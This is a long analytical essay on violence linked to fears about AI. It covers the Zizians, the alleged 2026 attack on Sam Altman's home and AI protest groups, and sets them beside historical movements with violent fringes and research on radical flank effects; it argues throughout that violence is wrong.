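Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. She attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), wrote a long blog and gathered a few friends, some of whom lived with her on boats to avoid the region's rents. Outsiders named the group after her, but her lawyer says she rejects the term "Zizian", according to Newsday.

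By 2019 LaSota had turned against the community's institutions. She accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, of mistreating transgender women. She also accused MIRI of paying off a blackmailer, which she considered a betrayal of the decision theory its researchers had developed. That November she and three others, in robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a retreat for CFAR's alumni in Sonoma County, and police arrested them. The group was therefore openly hostile to the mainstream organisations three years before the first death.

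WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* lists six deaths since 2022. Two of the six were members of the group.

| When and where | Who died | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | A member of the group, during an attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, who survived | Two associates |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
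| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and a member of the group, in a shootout after a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death |

The courts have moved slowly. In January 2026 the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) reported that associates of the group had disrupted proceedings in a California murder case. Youngblut faces a federal murder charge and a possible death sentence, but had no trial date by late June, according to VTDigger (2026). That month Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder and with conspiracy. The lead prosecutor said he was certain she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, but admitted, "We don't have a smoking gun." WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* describes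 a 20-page handwritten letter from 2025 in which Zajko denied the killings and defended LaSota.

The reported charges against LaSota concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstructing the investigation of the Zajko deaths, and none accuses her of killing anyone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive* announced a federal indictment alleging that she had several firearms, including a .50-calibre rifle, while she was a fugitive. She pleaded not guilty at a hearing where, The Banner reports, she called the case part of a "genocide" against transgender people. In June a judge's order for a mental competency evaluation was delaying her Maryland cases. On 12 November *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would represent herself in the federal gun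 case.

### From refusing blackmail to always fighting back

The Zizian idea that most clearly comes from rationalism is about how to respond to threats. Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed a decision theory in which people should choose as if setting a policy that others can predict. For this reason, LessWrong users thought that refusing all blackmail would defeat Roko's basilisk.

Refusing to pay is very different from attacking the person who makes the threat. According to Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk, the Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. The attraction of this policy, and its flaw, are easy to see in a simple model. Suppose that someone known to give in faces a threat with probability $t_y$ and loses $L$ each time. Someone known to fight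 faces it with probability $t_f$ and loses $F$. Fighting is the better policy for that person only if

$$t_f \times F < t_y \times L$$

If everyone could read her mind perfectly and the threat existed only to make her give in, $t_f$ would be zero. A policy of fighting would then do her no harm, however terrible a fight would be, because no fight would ever happen. But suppose a tenant has a 50% chance of facing an eviction that would cost her $10,000, and the injury or prison time from a violent fight would be as bad for her as losing $5 million. To be worth it, her reputation for fighting would have to reduce the chance of an eviction notice from 50% to below 0.1%. A landlord who has never heard of decision theory will send the notice anyway, and an officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's policy. The model also leaves out the harm to the landlord and the officer, which any decent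 person would include.

Other Zizian beliefs were mostly the group's own. Members thought that the two halves of a brain could be separate people, and they practised what Brennan calls "hemispheric sleep", in which one half supposedly sleeps while the other stays awake. Many effective altruists care about animals, but the Zizians' veganism was much more absolute. The Zizians and ordinary rationalists both believed that AI might destroy the world, were interested in predictable policies, and were willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion.

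Brennan is certain that the theory about threats caused the violence. The best evidence is that the Zizians had spent years arguing coherently for it before they had weapons. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which counts against the idea that she controlled her followers by isolating them. But Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview, and that any account of its inner life is speculative.

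Some of the deaths support Brennan's explanation more than others. Drawing a gun at a traffic stop follows from a policy of always escalating, but armed people who fear arrest sometimes do it without any theory. Lind was the main witness in the case against several Zizians, and criminals with no such theory also kill witnesses. The motive for the Zajko killings is unknown. The couple's daughter had been estranged from them for about a year, and on the day they died her mother texted her to apologise for the rift, according to the Associated Press (2026). The prosecutor said it was difficult to know what the tipping point had been.

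None of the four victims from outside the group worked on AI, so fear of an AI catastrophe doesn't explain whom the attackers chose, although it may have made them feel that everything they did was enormously important. People with mainstream concerns about AI didn't recommend anything like these acts. If Brennan is right about the motive, rationalist ideas made the violence easier to justify for people who had added their own premises.

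### Brennan's search for causes

Brennan counts the Zizians among perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community's history. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with these groups, and others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Because of these personal ties, some people talked who would have refused an outside reporter, but Brennan also had reasons to be kind to the community.

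Two of the groups went wrong without killing anyone. Leverage Research, an independent organisation, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another, and they called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival that took some of its ideas from a role-playing game. Former members said its leader manipulated them, partly by teaching that everyone is secretly selfish. One thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs.

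Brennan traces part of the trouble to the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that founded the community. They seem to promise a way of thinking that will solve readers' problems and let them help save the world. This promise appeals most to people with serious problems, many of whom are mentally ill, unemployed or cut off from their families. When they join the community, they find ordinary people with no special technique, and some then attach themselves to anyone who claims to have one. People with nowhere else to live find it hard to leave.

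Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs had mattered more than sleeplessness or a leader's tricks. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning they act on everything a belief implies, and people who have "agency", meaning they pursue their goals even when that requires breaking rules. Brennan thinks this combination is dangerous, particularly for those who can't judge the ideas themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, said that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

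Fear of AI made this worse. Someone who expects human extinction but lacks the skills to work on AI safety may feel desperate and useless, and will join almost any project that offers a part in preventing it. One person familiar with the Zizians said they had found "a story in which they matter". In such a story, quarrels over housework seemed to affect the fate of the world, and a gunfight with the police could seem just as ordinary.

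Groups also did badly when members lived, worked and dated only among themselves, and when they spent their days analysing one another. One former member recalled ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of future betrayal. Groups with a practical task did better, including a team at Leverage that was developing a cryptocurrency. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also did better. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, unemployed and convinced that the future of the universe depended on whether he got out of bed. He learned to program and now does it for a living, and he gives to charity. He had the same ideas as many people who came to harm, and some of the same troubles, so neither the ideas nor the troubles were enough to cause disaster.

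These comparisons all involve groups from one community, and the people who made them already knew how each group had ended. A group may also start to analyse itself because it is failing. Without comparable figures for other communities, nobody can say whether rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". If 6 of, say, 200 rationalist houses and projects went badly wrong, that would be 3%, but nobody could tell whether that was high without counting the failures among start-ups, drama schools or new churches whose members were equally young and idealistic.

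Brennan's advice doesn't depend on that comparison. It includes what rationalists call ethical injunctions, which are rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has a very good argument for breaking them. Probability theory supports such rules. Suppose that one in a thousand of the arguments for killing somebody that people encounter is sound. A careful reasoner accepts 95% of the sound arguments and only 5% of the unsound ones. The chance that an argument she accepts is sound is then

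$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 2\%$$

Although she judges arguments well, she would be wrong 98% of the times she was convinced. Someone who refused to consider killing at all would make far fewer mistakes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The April attack is much more directly connected to warnings about AI. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to a gate at Altman's home. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was injured.

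The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) announced charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, to which Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

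In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not then seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

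Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. According to court documents quoted by Fortune (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". He also allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill, according to The Spectator. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

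If the document is genuine, the connection to fears about AI is probably not a coincidence, because the alleged target ran a leading AI company and the stated reason was extinction. This is compatible with the defence's account, since people with psychosis often build their delusions from fears common in their society. A court or a psychiatrist could learn more from the order of events. If Moreno-Gama held these beliefs calmly for a long time and became violent only when he fell ill, the illness would explain the violence better than the beliefs do. The beliefs would deserve more of the blame if he had planned an attack while he was well.

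In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout. The call is slim evidence of a conspiracy, and only Moreno-Gama has reportedly been charged. If investigators found that he had spent time in a campaign group's online chat, the group's responsibility would depend on what people there had said to him. It would share the blame if they had encouraged him, but if they had told him violence was wrong, they would have been trying to prevent the attack.

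Two nights later, police arrested two more people after someone fired shots near Altman's house. OpenAI says the shooting had nothing to do with him. Unless evidence contradicts that, critics should count only one attack that weekend.

### Stop AI and PauseAI

The two best-known protest groups use different methods. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. It lobbies politicians and asks volunteers to keep protests peaceful and legal. Stop AI, a smaller group in the Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and openly breaks the law, for instance by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices and waiting for the police. Its members call this nonviolent civil disobedience. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats both groups as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism".

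In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member, who had refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Members feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him and warned the police, and OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay indoors. The assault is the group's allegation, not a court finding.

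A critic can fairly say that Stop AI's cause attracted, or produced, a man whose own colleagues thought he might kill for it. But those colleagues reported him before anyone outside the group had been hurt, even though this brought the group terrible publicity. Their report is better evidence of a commitment to nonviolence than a condemnation after an attack, which every group has an incentive to publish. It is evidence about only one small organisation, though. PauseAI has different leaders and rules, and deserves neither credit nor blame for what Stop AI did.

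Radical aims don't imply violent methods. The Lowy Institute mentions Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement that wants to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and nonviolent means. That is a far more extreme goal than a pause in AI training.

### Warnings, boasts and older ideas

One explanation that researchers of political violence offer for attacks on AI companies and other technology is that talk of extinction frightens some people into violence. Jordyn Abrams, of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues in Tech Policy Press that discussion of AI should rest on facts rather than fear, to avoid further escalation. In an article published by the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, Mauro Lubrano describes three themes in the history of resistance to machines: threats to people's livelihoods, to their ties to each other and to nature, and to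 humanity's survival. Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, associates a particularly violent strain of extremism with the fear that humanity won't survive.

Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published in November 2026 by the extremism research network GNET, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But the association doesn't show which came first. People who already feel that society has betrayed them may be more likely both to fear its technology and to excuse attacks on its leaders. Fear of technology also includes fear of unemployment and surveillance, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of extinction warnings. And most people who tell pollsters that violence can be justified never commit any.

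Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, puts more of the blame on the industry. At an event in Washington in July, reported by The National, he said the problem comes from "AI evangelism", in which executives describe AI as unstoppable and certain to change everything. People who expect to lose their jobs and hear that nothing can prevent it may conclude that violence is their only option. He also thinks people have had little time to adapt because AI has spread much faster than the car or the telephone did.

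Others emphasise ideas much older than the AI industry. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, sent and planted bombs from 1978 to 1995 because he thought industrial society had escaped human control. Lubrano told the Washington audience that Kaczynski is more popular now than during his bombing campaign, partly because young people share his sayings online without knowing much about his crimes. In June, GNET (2026) wrote that people who share the outlook he influenced see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which people are cogs, and AI as a powerful symbol of that machine. Anarchists, radical environmentalists and eco-fascists have adopted versions of this outlook.

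These explanations imply different targets. Someone frightened by extinction would probably attack the companies that build the most advanced AI, while someone angry about jobs or electricity bills might attack a data centre. A follower of Kaczynski could choose almost any machine. The National lists incidents of all these kinds. Besides the attack on Altman's house, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis council member who had supported a data centre. The Justice Department says that opposition to data centres was one motive in a foiled plot against a White House sporting event in June. In the United States and Canada, plots against 5G phone masts and similar equipment have risen sharply. Extinction warnings could plausibly have influenced the attack on Altman's house, but they have no obvious connection with phone masts.

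It would also be surprising for rationalist ideas to produce followers of Kaczynski, since many rationalists want safe AI to help humanity cure ageing and settle space. A person could easily combine Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction with Kaczynski's hatred of machines, and Moreno-Gama's choice of name suggests he may have done something similar. But he would not have learned to hate machines on LessWrong.

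The explanations also imply different remedies. Abrams recommends that people speak less apocalyptically. Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano would give frightened people more influence over the technology, and Veilleux-Lepage praises New York's temporary moratorium on data centres for this reason. A group such as PauseAI may prevent some violence by giving people something lawful to do if desperation is the cause, but it may add to the danger if the cause is frightening talk. Nobody has tested this, though researchers could follow people who join such groups and compare them with equally worried people who don't.

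Both remedies are hard to apply honestly. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone can't make that sound reassuring without misleading people. But she can avoid presenting 10% as a certainty, explain what governments could do about the risk, and say plainly that violence would be wrong and would not work. Executives could stop describing their commercial plans as inevitable.

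Loose use of the word "extremism" would make all these theories harder to test. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects that the label now covers people worried about water, jobs and surveillance. According to the magazine, companies had built or won approval for 1,416 data centres across 45 American states in 2025 alone, and many neighbours opposed them. The two researchers at the Washington event agreed that such opposition is not extremism. If officials counted peaceful critics as extremists, criticism of AI would appear to be linked to extremism simply because of how they had defined the word.

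### Dangerous beliefs and true ones

An attack by someone who fears AI is no more evidence that AI is safe than the existence of foolish believers is. Nor does a belief's power to motivate attacks show that it is false. If a man burns down a factory because he has read that it is poisoning his town's river, his belief is dangerous because it involves many lives at risk, little time to act and a culprit he can find, whether or not the river is poisoned. The claim that a few companies may soon build something that kills everyone has the same features, and would even if it were completely wrong.

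A critic might reply that such beliefs spread because they are exciting. If people adopt the fear of AI partly because it gives them "a story in which they matter", the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence that it is true. This is a reasonable point, but at most it justifies returning to the estimate readers would have made without those people. It also applies to the other side, since an engineer who believes he is building a machine that will end disease and poverty has an exciting story too, and often a large salary that gives him another motive to believe it.

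Whether a belief is dangerous matters to anyone deciding what to do about it. An attacker needs to be right about much more than AI. He has to believe that killing one executive would make a catastrophe less likely, even though, as Yudkowsky has argued, the company would appoint another and its competitors would carry on. He also has to believe that he is entitled to kill, and that he hasn't been convinced by a bad argument, as many people have. These extra beliefs are the weakest part of his reasoning, and people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can still reject all of them.

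## What the extremes of other movements showed

Other movements have had supporters who killed people or burned down buildings, and some made their claims long enough ago that we know how those claims turned out. We can use those cases as a rough test of whether people at the time would have reached the right conclusion by judging each movement's central claim by its most extreme members.

The answer depends partly on whether a movement's claim was factual or moral. Events can settle a factual claim, such as a forecast of famine, but not a moral one, such as the claim that slavery is wrong, because a moral cause can lose a war or an election without being mistaken. The claim that AI may kill or disempower much of humanity is factual, so movements that made factual claims are the closer parallels, although people on both sides more often cite moral movements.

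### Moral causes with violent supporters

In May 1856 the American abolitionist John Brown and a few followers took five pro-slavery settlers from their cabins in Kansas and killed them. In October 1859 he led 21 men in a raid on the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to arm enslaved people and start an uprising. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. No uprising followed. Marines captured Brown within two days, and Virginia hanged him that December.

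William Lloyd Garrison, a pacifist who edited the leading abolitionist newspaper, called John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry "misguided, wild, and apparently insane", though well meant. Abraham Lincoln insisted that Brown was no Republican. But six prominent northerners had secretly given Brown money, and Henry David Thoreau praised him as a hero, so he was less of a fringe figure than Lincoln suggested.

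A Virginian who judged abolitionism by John Brown would have rejected a view nearly everyone now accepts. Brown was right about slavery, though he badly misjudged what would happen in his raid on Harpers Ferry. The Union's victory in the Civil War ended slavery but didn't show that it was wrong, since slavery would have been just as wrong if the Confederacy had won.

The violence of the British suffragettes is harder to call fringe. Between 1912 and 1914, members of the Women's Social and Political Union burned empty houses, churches and railway buildings and planted bombs, including one in a house being built for the chancellor, David Lloyd George. The group's leader, Emmeline Pankhurst, publicly accepted responsibility. The much larger National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Fawcett, kept to lawful methods and condemned the violence.

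The bacteriologist Almroth Wright judged the cause by these militants. In March 1912, after suffragettes had smashed shop windows across central London, he wrote to The Times attributing their militancy to mental disorder and arguing that women should not have the vote. Part of his argument was the factual claim that women in general were unsuited to politics. He was generalising from a few thousand militants to half the population, and a century of elections has not supported this claim. Most women over 30 could vote from 1918, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs brought these reforms forward or delayed them.

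Anyone defending a movement with violent supporters can easily cite the abolitionists and suffragettes, because most people now agree with them. The killings of American abortion providers are a harder case. Since 1993, opponents of abortion have murdered at least 11 people in attacks on clinics and their staff, including the doctors David Gunn in 1993 and George Tiller in 2009. The main anti-abortion organisations condemned the murders, but a few dozen activists signed statements calling such killings justifiable. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

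Nobody who supports abortion rights thinks the ruling proved the killers right about the moral status of a foetus, and few opponents of abortion think the killings count against their view. Both groups are reasoning correctly. Anyone who cites John Brown to show that violent supporters don't discredit a cause should also accept that Tiller's murderer doesn't discredit opposition to abortion.

### Factual claims with violent or lawless supporters

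In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes mainstream climate science, put a photograph of Ted Kaczynski on a billboard beside a Chicago motorway. The caption had him say that he still believed in global warming and ask, "Do you?" Heartland explained the campaign by arguing that belief in global warming was not mainstream and that some very disturbed people used it to justify terrible acts. It took the billboard down within about a day, after complaints, including some from its own allies.

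Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23, but he was attacking technology in general and had no part in measuring the climate. The Earth Liberation Front is a better example of an environmentalist extreme. Its members set fires at a Colorado ski resort in 1998 that did about $12 million of damage, and large environmental organisations condemned its arson. The planet kept warming, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average. Anyone who followed the billboard's advice and rejected global warming because Kaczynski believed in it would have been wrong about something that temperature measurements could settle.

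An extreme act can produce good evidence. In May 1984 members of the Animal Liberation Front broke into a University of Pennsylvania laboratory where researchers gave baboons severe head injuries to study brain damage. They stole more than 60 hours of the researchers' own videotapes, some of which showed staff joking about injured animals. The university condemned the theft, but the tapes were genuine, and in 1985 the federal health department suspended the laboratory's funding. The burglary gave officials a reason to check that nobody had doctored the tapes. Once they had checked, it had no further bearing on how the laboratory treated its animals. The tapes could not settle the larger moral claim that people should not use animals at all.

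The fear of overpopulation is probably the closest parallel to the fear of AI, because educated people with influence over governments forecast mass death. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million. The worst conduct connected with this fear was the Indian government's. During a state of emergency between 1975 and 1977, it pressed or forced millions of people into sterilisation, including more than six million men in a single year.

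Ehrlich's forecast failed mainly because new varieties of wheat and rice produced much larger harvests, and a sceptic in 1976 could already have pointed to the harvest figures. The forced sterilisations were poor evidence that the forecast was wrong, but they did show that officials who believed in a coming catastrophe were willing to abuse people to prevent it. That is a good reason to limit such officials' powers whether or not they are right. Because Ehrlich had said that no emergency programme could help, he can't claim that people prevented the disaster by heeding his warning. Most people who warn about AI think that governments could prevent the disaster, so their forecast will be harder to test, because if nothing happens they may say that the precautions worked.

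### When strange conduct was a warning

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would destroy much of North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. She said the forecast came from beings on another planet, whose messages she wrote down in a trance-like state. An outsider who dismissed the forecast because her group seemed odd would have been correct, but the best reason to dismiss it was its source. The forecast would have deserved no more belief if she had belonged to an ordinary suburban church and obtained the date in the same way.

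Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter placed observers in the group and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). According to the book, the members who were together when the flood failed to arrive became more convinced and began looking for converts. The story became the standard illustration of cognitive dissonance, Festinger's theory of how people deal with conflicts between what they believe and what they see. It is also often used against anyone who predicts the end of the world, since it suggests that a failed prediction only makes such people more certain.

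Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using Festinger's recently opened archival papers. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, that most members gave up the belief soon afterwards, and that Martin herself recanted. The researchers had also interfered. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority. Kelly concludes that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

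If Kelly is right, scholars repeated a misleading story about a strange group for nearly seventy years, partly because the story was so good. Some believers do keep their faith after a prophecy fails. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not, a minority reinterpreted the date and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. But the case Kelly disputes is the most famous example, and it no longer supports the idea that a failed forecast usually strengthens belief. A critic who expects AI forecasters to react this way needs evidence about them specifically.

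Peoples Temple was different because the extremist was its leader. Jim Jones built a large, racially mixed church in California that fed the poor and campaigned for left-wing politicians, and San Francisco's mayor appointed him to the city's housing authority. In 1977 the magazine New West published former members' accounts of beatings, faked healings and pressure to hand over property, and Jones moved to a settlement in Guyana. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had escaped from the settlement, swore in an affidavit that he was rehearsing a mass suicide. On 18 November, after his gunmen murdered the visiting congressman Leo Ryan and four other people, Jones had his followers drink poison. More than 900 people died that day, about a third of them children.

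People who judged Peoples Temple by the early reports of abuse would have judged it correctly, and taking those reports seriously might have saved lives. The abuse was central to the Temple by every test, since Jones ordered it, the organisation carried it out, and members who objected had to flee. The reports also addressed what outsiders most needed to know, whether Jones could safely hold power over other people. They had no bearing on the Temple's claim that Black and white Americans should live as equals, and Jonestown has not discredited racial equality.

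### Choosing analogies after the fact

Anyone can pick cases like these, knowing how they ended, to support a conclusion already reached. Defenders of AI safety will pick John Brown and the climate billboard, and critics will pick Dorothy Martin and Jim Jones.

An invented example shows why such lists prove so little. Suppose that 100 past movements made important claims, of which 40 were right and 60 were wrong. Suppose also that wrong movements were twice as likely to have a violent fringe:

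| | Claim was right | Claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Had a violent fringe | 8 | 24 |
| Had none | 32 | 36 |

A violent fringe would then be evidence against a movement's claim, since only 8 of the 32 movements with one (25%) were right, compared with 40% of all the movements. A defender could still write a persuasive essay by naming the eight that were right. If violent fringes were equally common among movements that were right and movements that were wrong, they would not be evidence either way, but critics could still name plenty of violent movements that were wrong. Examples therefore can't show whether a violent fringe is evidence against a claim. That requires knowing how common such fringes are in each group.

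The problem is worse because people mostly remember movements that won or ended in horror. Hundreds of mistaken campaigns with peaceful members survive only in local newspapers, so people know of few examples for the bottom right of the table. People also describe a movement's extremes differently once it has won. Britain has put up statues to both Pankhurst and Fawcett, and schoolchildren may learn about the arson only as a colourful detail, if at all.

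The lesson people draw from an extreme figure can even depend on when they draw it. Carrie Nation became famous after 1900 for smashing up Kansas saloons with a hatchet. When Prohibition took effect across the United States in 1920, she looked like an eccentric pioneer of a cause that had won. After its repeal in 1933, she looked like an early sign of fanaticism, though her conduct and the arguments about drink had not changed.

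A fairer test would choose its cases without regard to how they turned out. A historian could list every organised warning of disaster that appeared in several newspapers in, say, 1900, 1930 and 1960, record which groups had violent or bizarre members, and only then look up which disasters occurred. Nobody seems to have done this. Until somebody does, the historical cases can show that a claim may be true despite terrible supporters and that a group's internal abuses may predict worse ones, but not how often either happens.

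### What extremes do to public support

Sociologists have written extensively about whether a movement's extreme members help or harm everyone else in it. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines such effects as the harm or benefit that radical groups' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate ones. These studies measure how extremes change public support, not what extremes are evidence of. A radical flank could make a moderate group more popular even if the danger it warned about did not exist. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Activist's Dilemma*, the sociologist Robb Willer and his co-authors point out that the American, French, Russian and Cuban revolutions all won broad support despite their extreme methods. Those revolutionaries disagreed with one another about property, religion and democracy, so they can't all have been right.

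The research began with Herbert Haines's work in the 1980s on the civil rights movement. He collected figures on the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) summarises his finding that moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the appearance of radicals had made white donors support the moderates instead of turning against the whole movement.

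Morgan thought the book worth reading but noted that Haines had to estimate, or do without, 46% of the income data. Haines also left out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although he credited them with making moderates look acceptable. Donors had other reasons to give in the 1960s, including sympathy for marchers they had seen police beat on television. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, describes a later study by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, which found that funding declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. That fits Haines's theory, but it would also fit a simpler one, that donors give to whatever is in the news. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) list several scholars who agree with Haines about Black Power, but warn that research in this field reflects "biases of case selection and context".

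Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who reads about which group. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports one experiment with 1,116 Americans about animal rights and another with 1,656 about the climate. Participants first read about an activist group that used either moderate or radical tactics. The radical animal rights group blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries, and the radical climate group threw stones and bottles at oil workers' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

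The moderate group did slightly better after a radical one. Its average support was 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights study, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 out of 100 in the climate study. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the answers makes the two comparable:

$$\frac{5.25 - 5.01}{1.70} \approx 0.14 \qquad\qquad \frac{73.15 - 69.31}{27.8} \approx 0.14$$

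This effect is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person who had read about radicals would be more supportive than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time. In the animal rights study, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a point, about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Radical goals without radical tactics made little difference to support for the moderates.

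Simpson and colleagues admit that their design may favour this result, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other, so the contrast was fresh. They also expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. Critics of AI safety were already trying this before Coxon resigned, for instance by calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and they did it more often afterwards.

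Two of the same researchers, Feinberg and Willer, had earlier found what looks like the opposite. With Chloe Kovacheff, they reported six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which had 3,399 participants in total according to Dolan's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). People who read about a movement that blocked motorways or vandalised property supported it less than people who read about milder protests. In five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less, even if they had agreed with it beforehand. The results are mostly compatible, because the earlier experiments measured support for the movement that had behaved badly and the later ones measured support for a separate group. But they conflict over the cause itself, since Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for animal welfare or climate policy in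 general.

Activists seem to be poor judges of how the public reacts to extreme tactics. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, Willer and his colleagues found that all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics, and that the activists expected them to win the public over.

### Climate protests as a natural experiment

Since 2022, road blockades and attacks on paintings have let researchers study real radicals instead of invented ones. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had YouGov survey 1,415 British adults just before and just after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the peer-reviewed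 version in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

The protest probably explains only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 in the survey, and each additional point of awareness went with 0.09 more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02, so at face value the radical group accounts for a third of the 0.06 rise in average support. A UN climate summit the same week may account for much of the rest. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with more support for climate policies, and if anything with slightly less.

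Over a longer period, Just Stop Oil became famous and disliked without changing what people thought about the climate. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably, yet 82% called climate change an important issue. In a separate survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, an end to new oil and gas licences. Nearly a third of the Daily Mail's printed articles about it contained words such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot". People could therefore know a lot about this extreme group while knowing almost nothing about what it was arguing for. Ministers also cited the group to justify harsher laws against protest, a harm that opinion polls about the climate would not measure.

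German evidence suggests that the effect of radical protests on attitudes to moderate activists depends on the audience's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after a burst of coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, commenters on left-leaning sites became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, while those on right-leaning sites became less favourable. Neither shift lasted. Commenters aren't typical readers, but a similar split over AI would not be surprising, since people who already distrust AI's critics would be the most likely to use an embarrassing episode against them.

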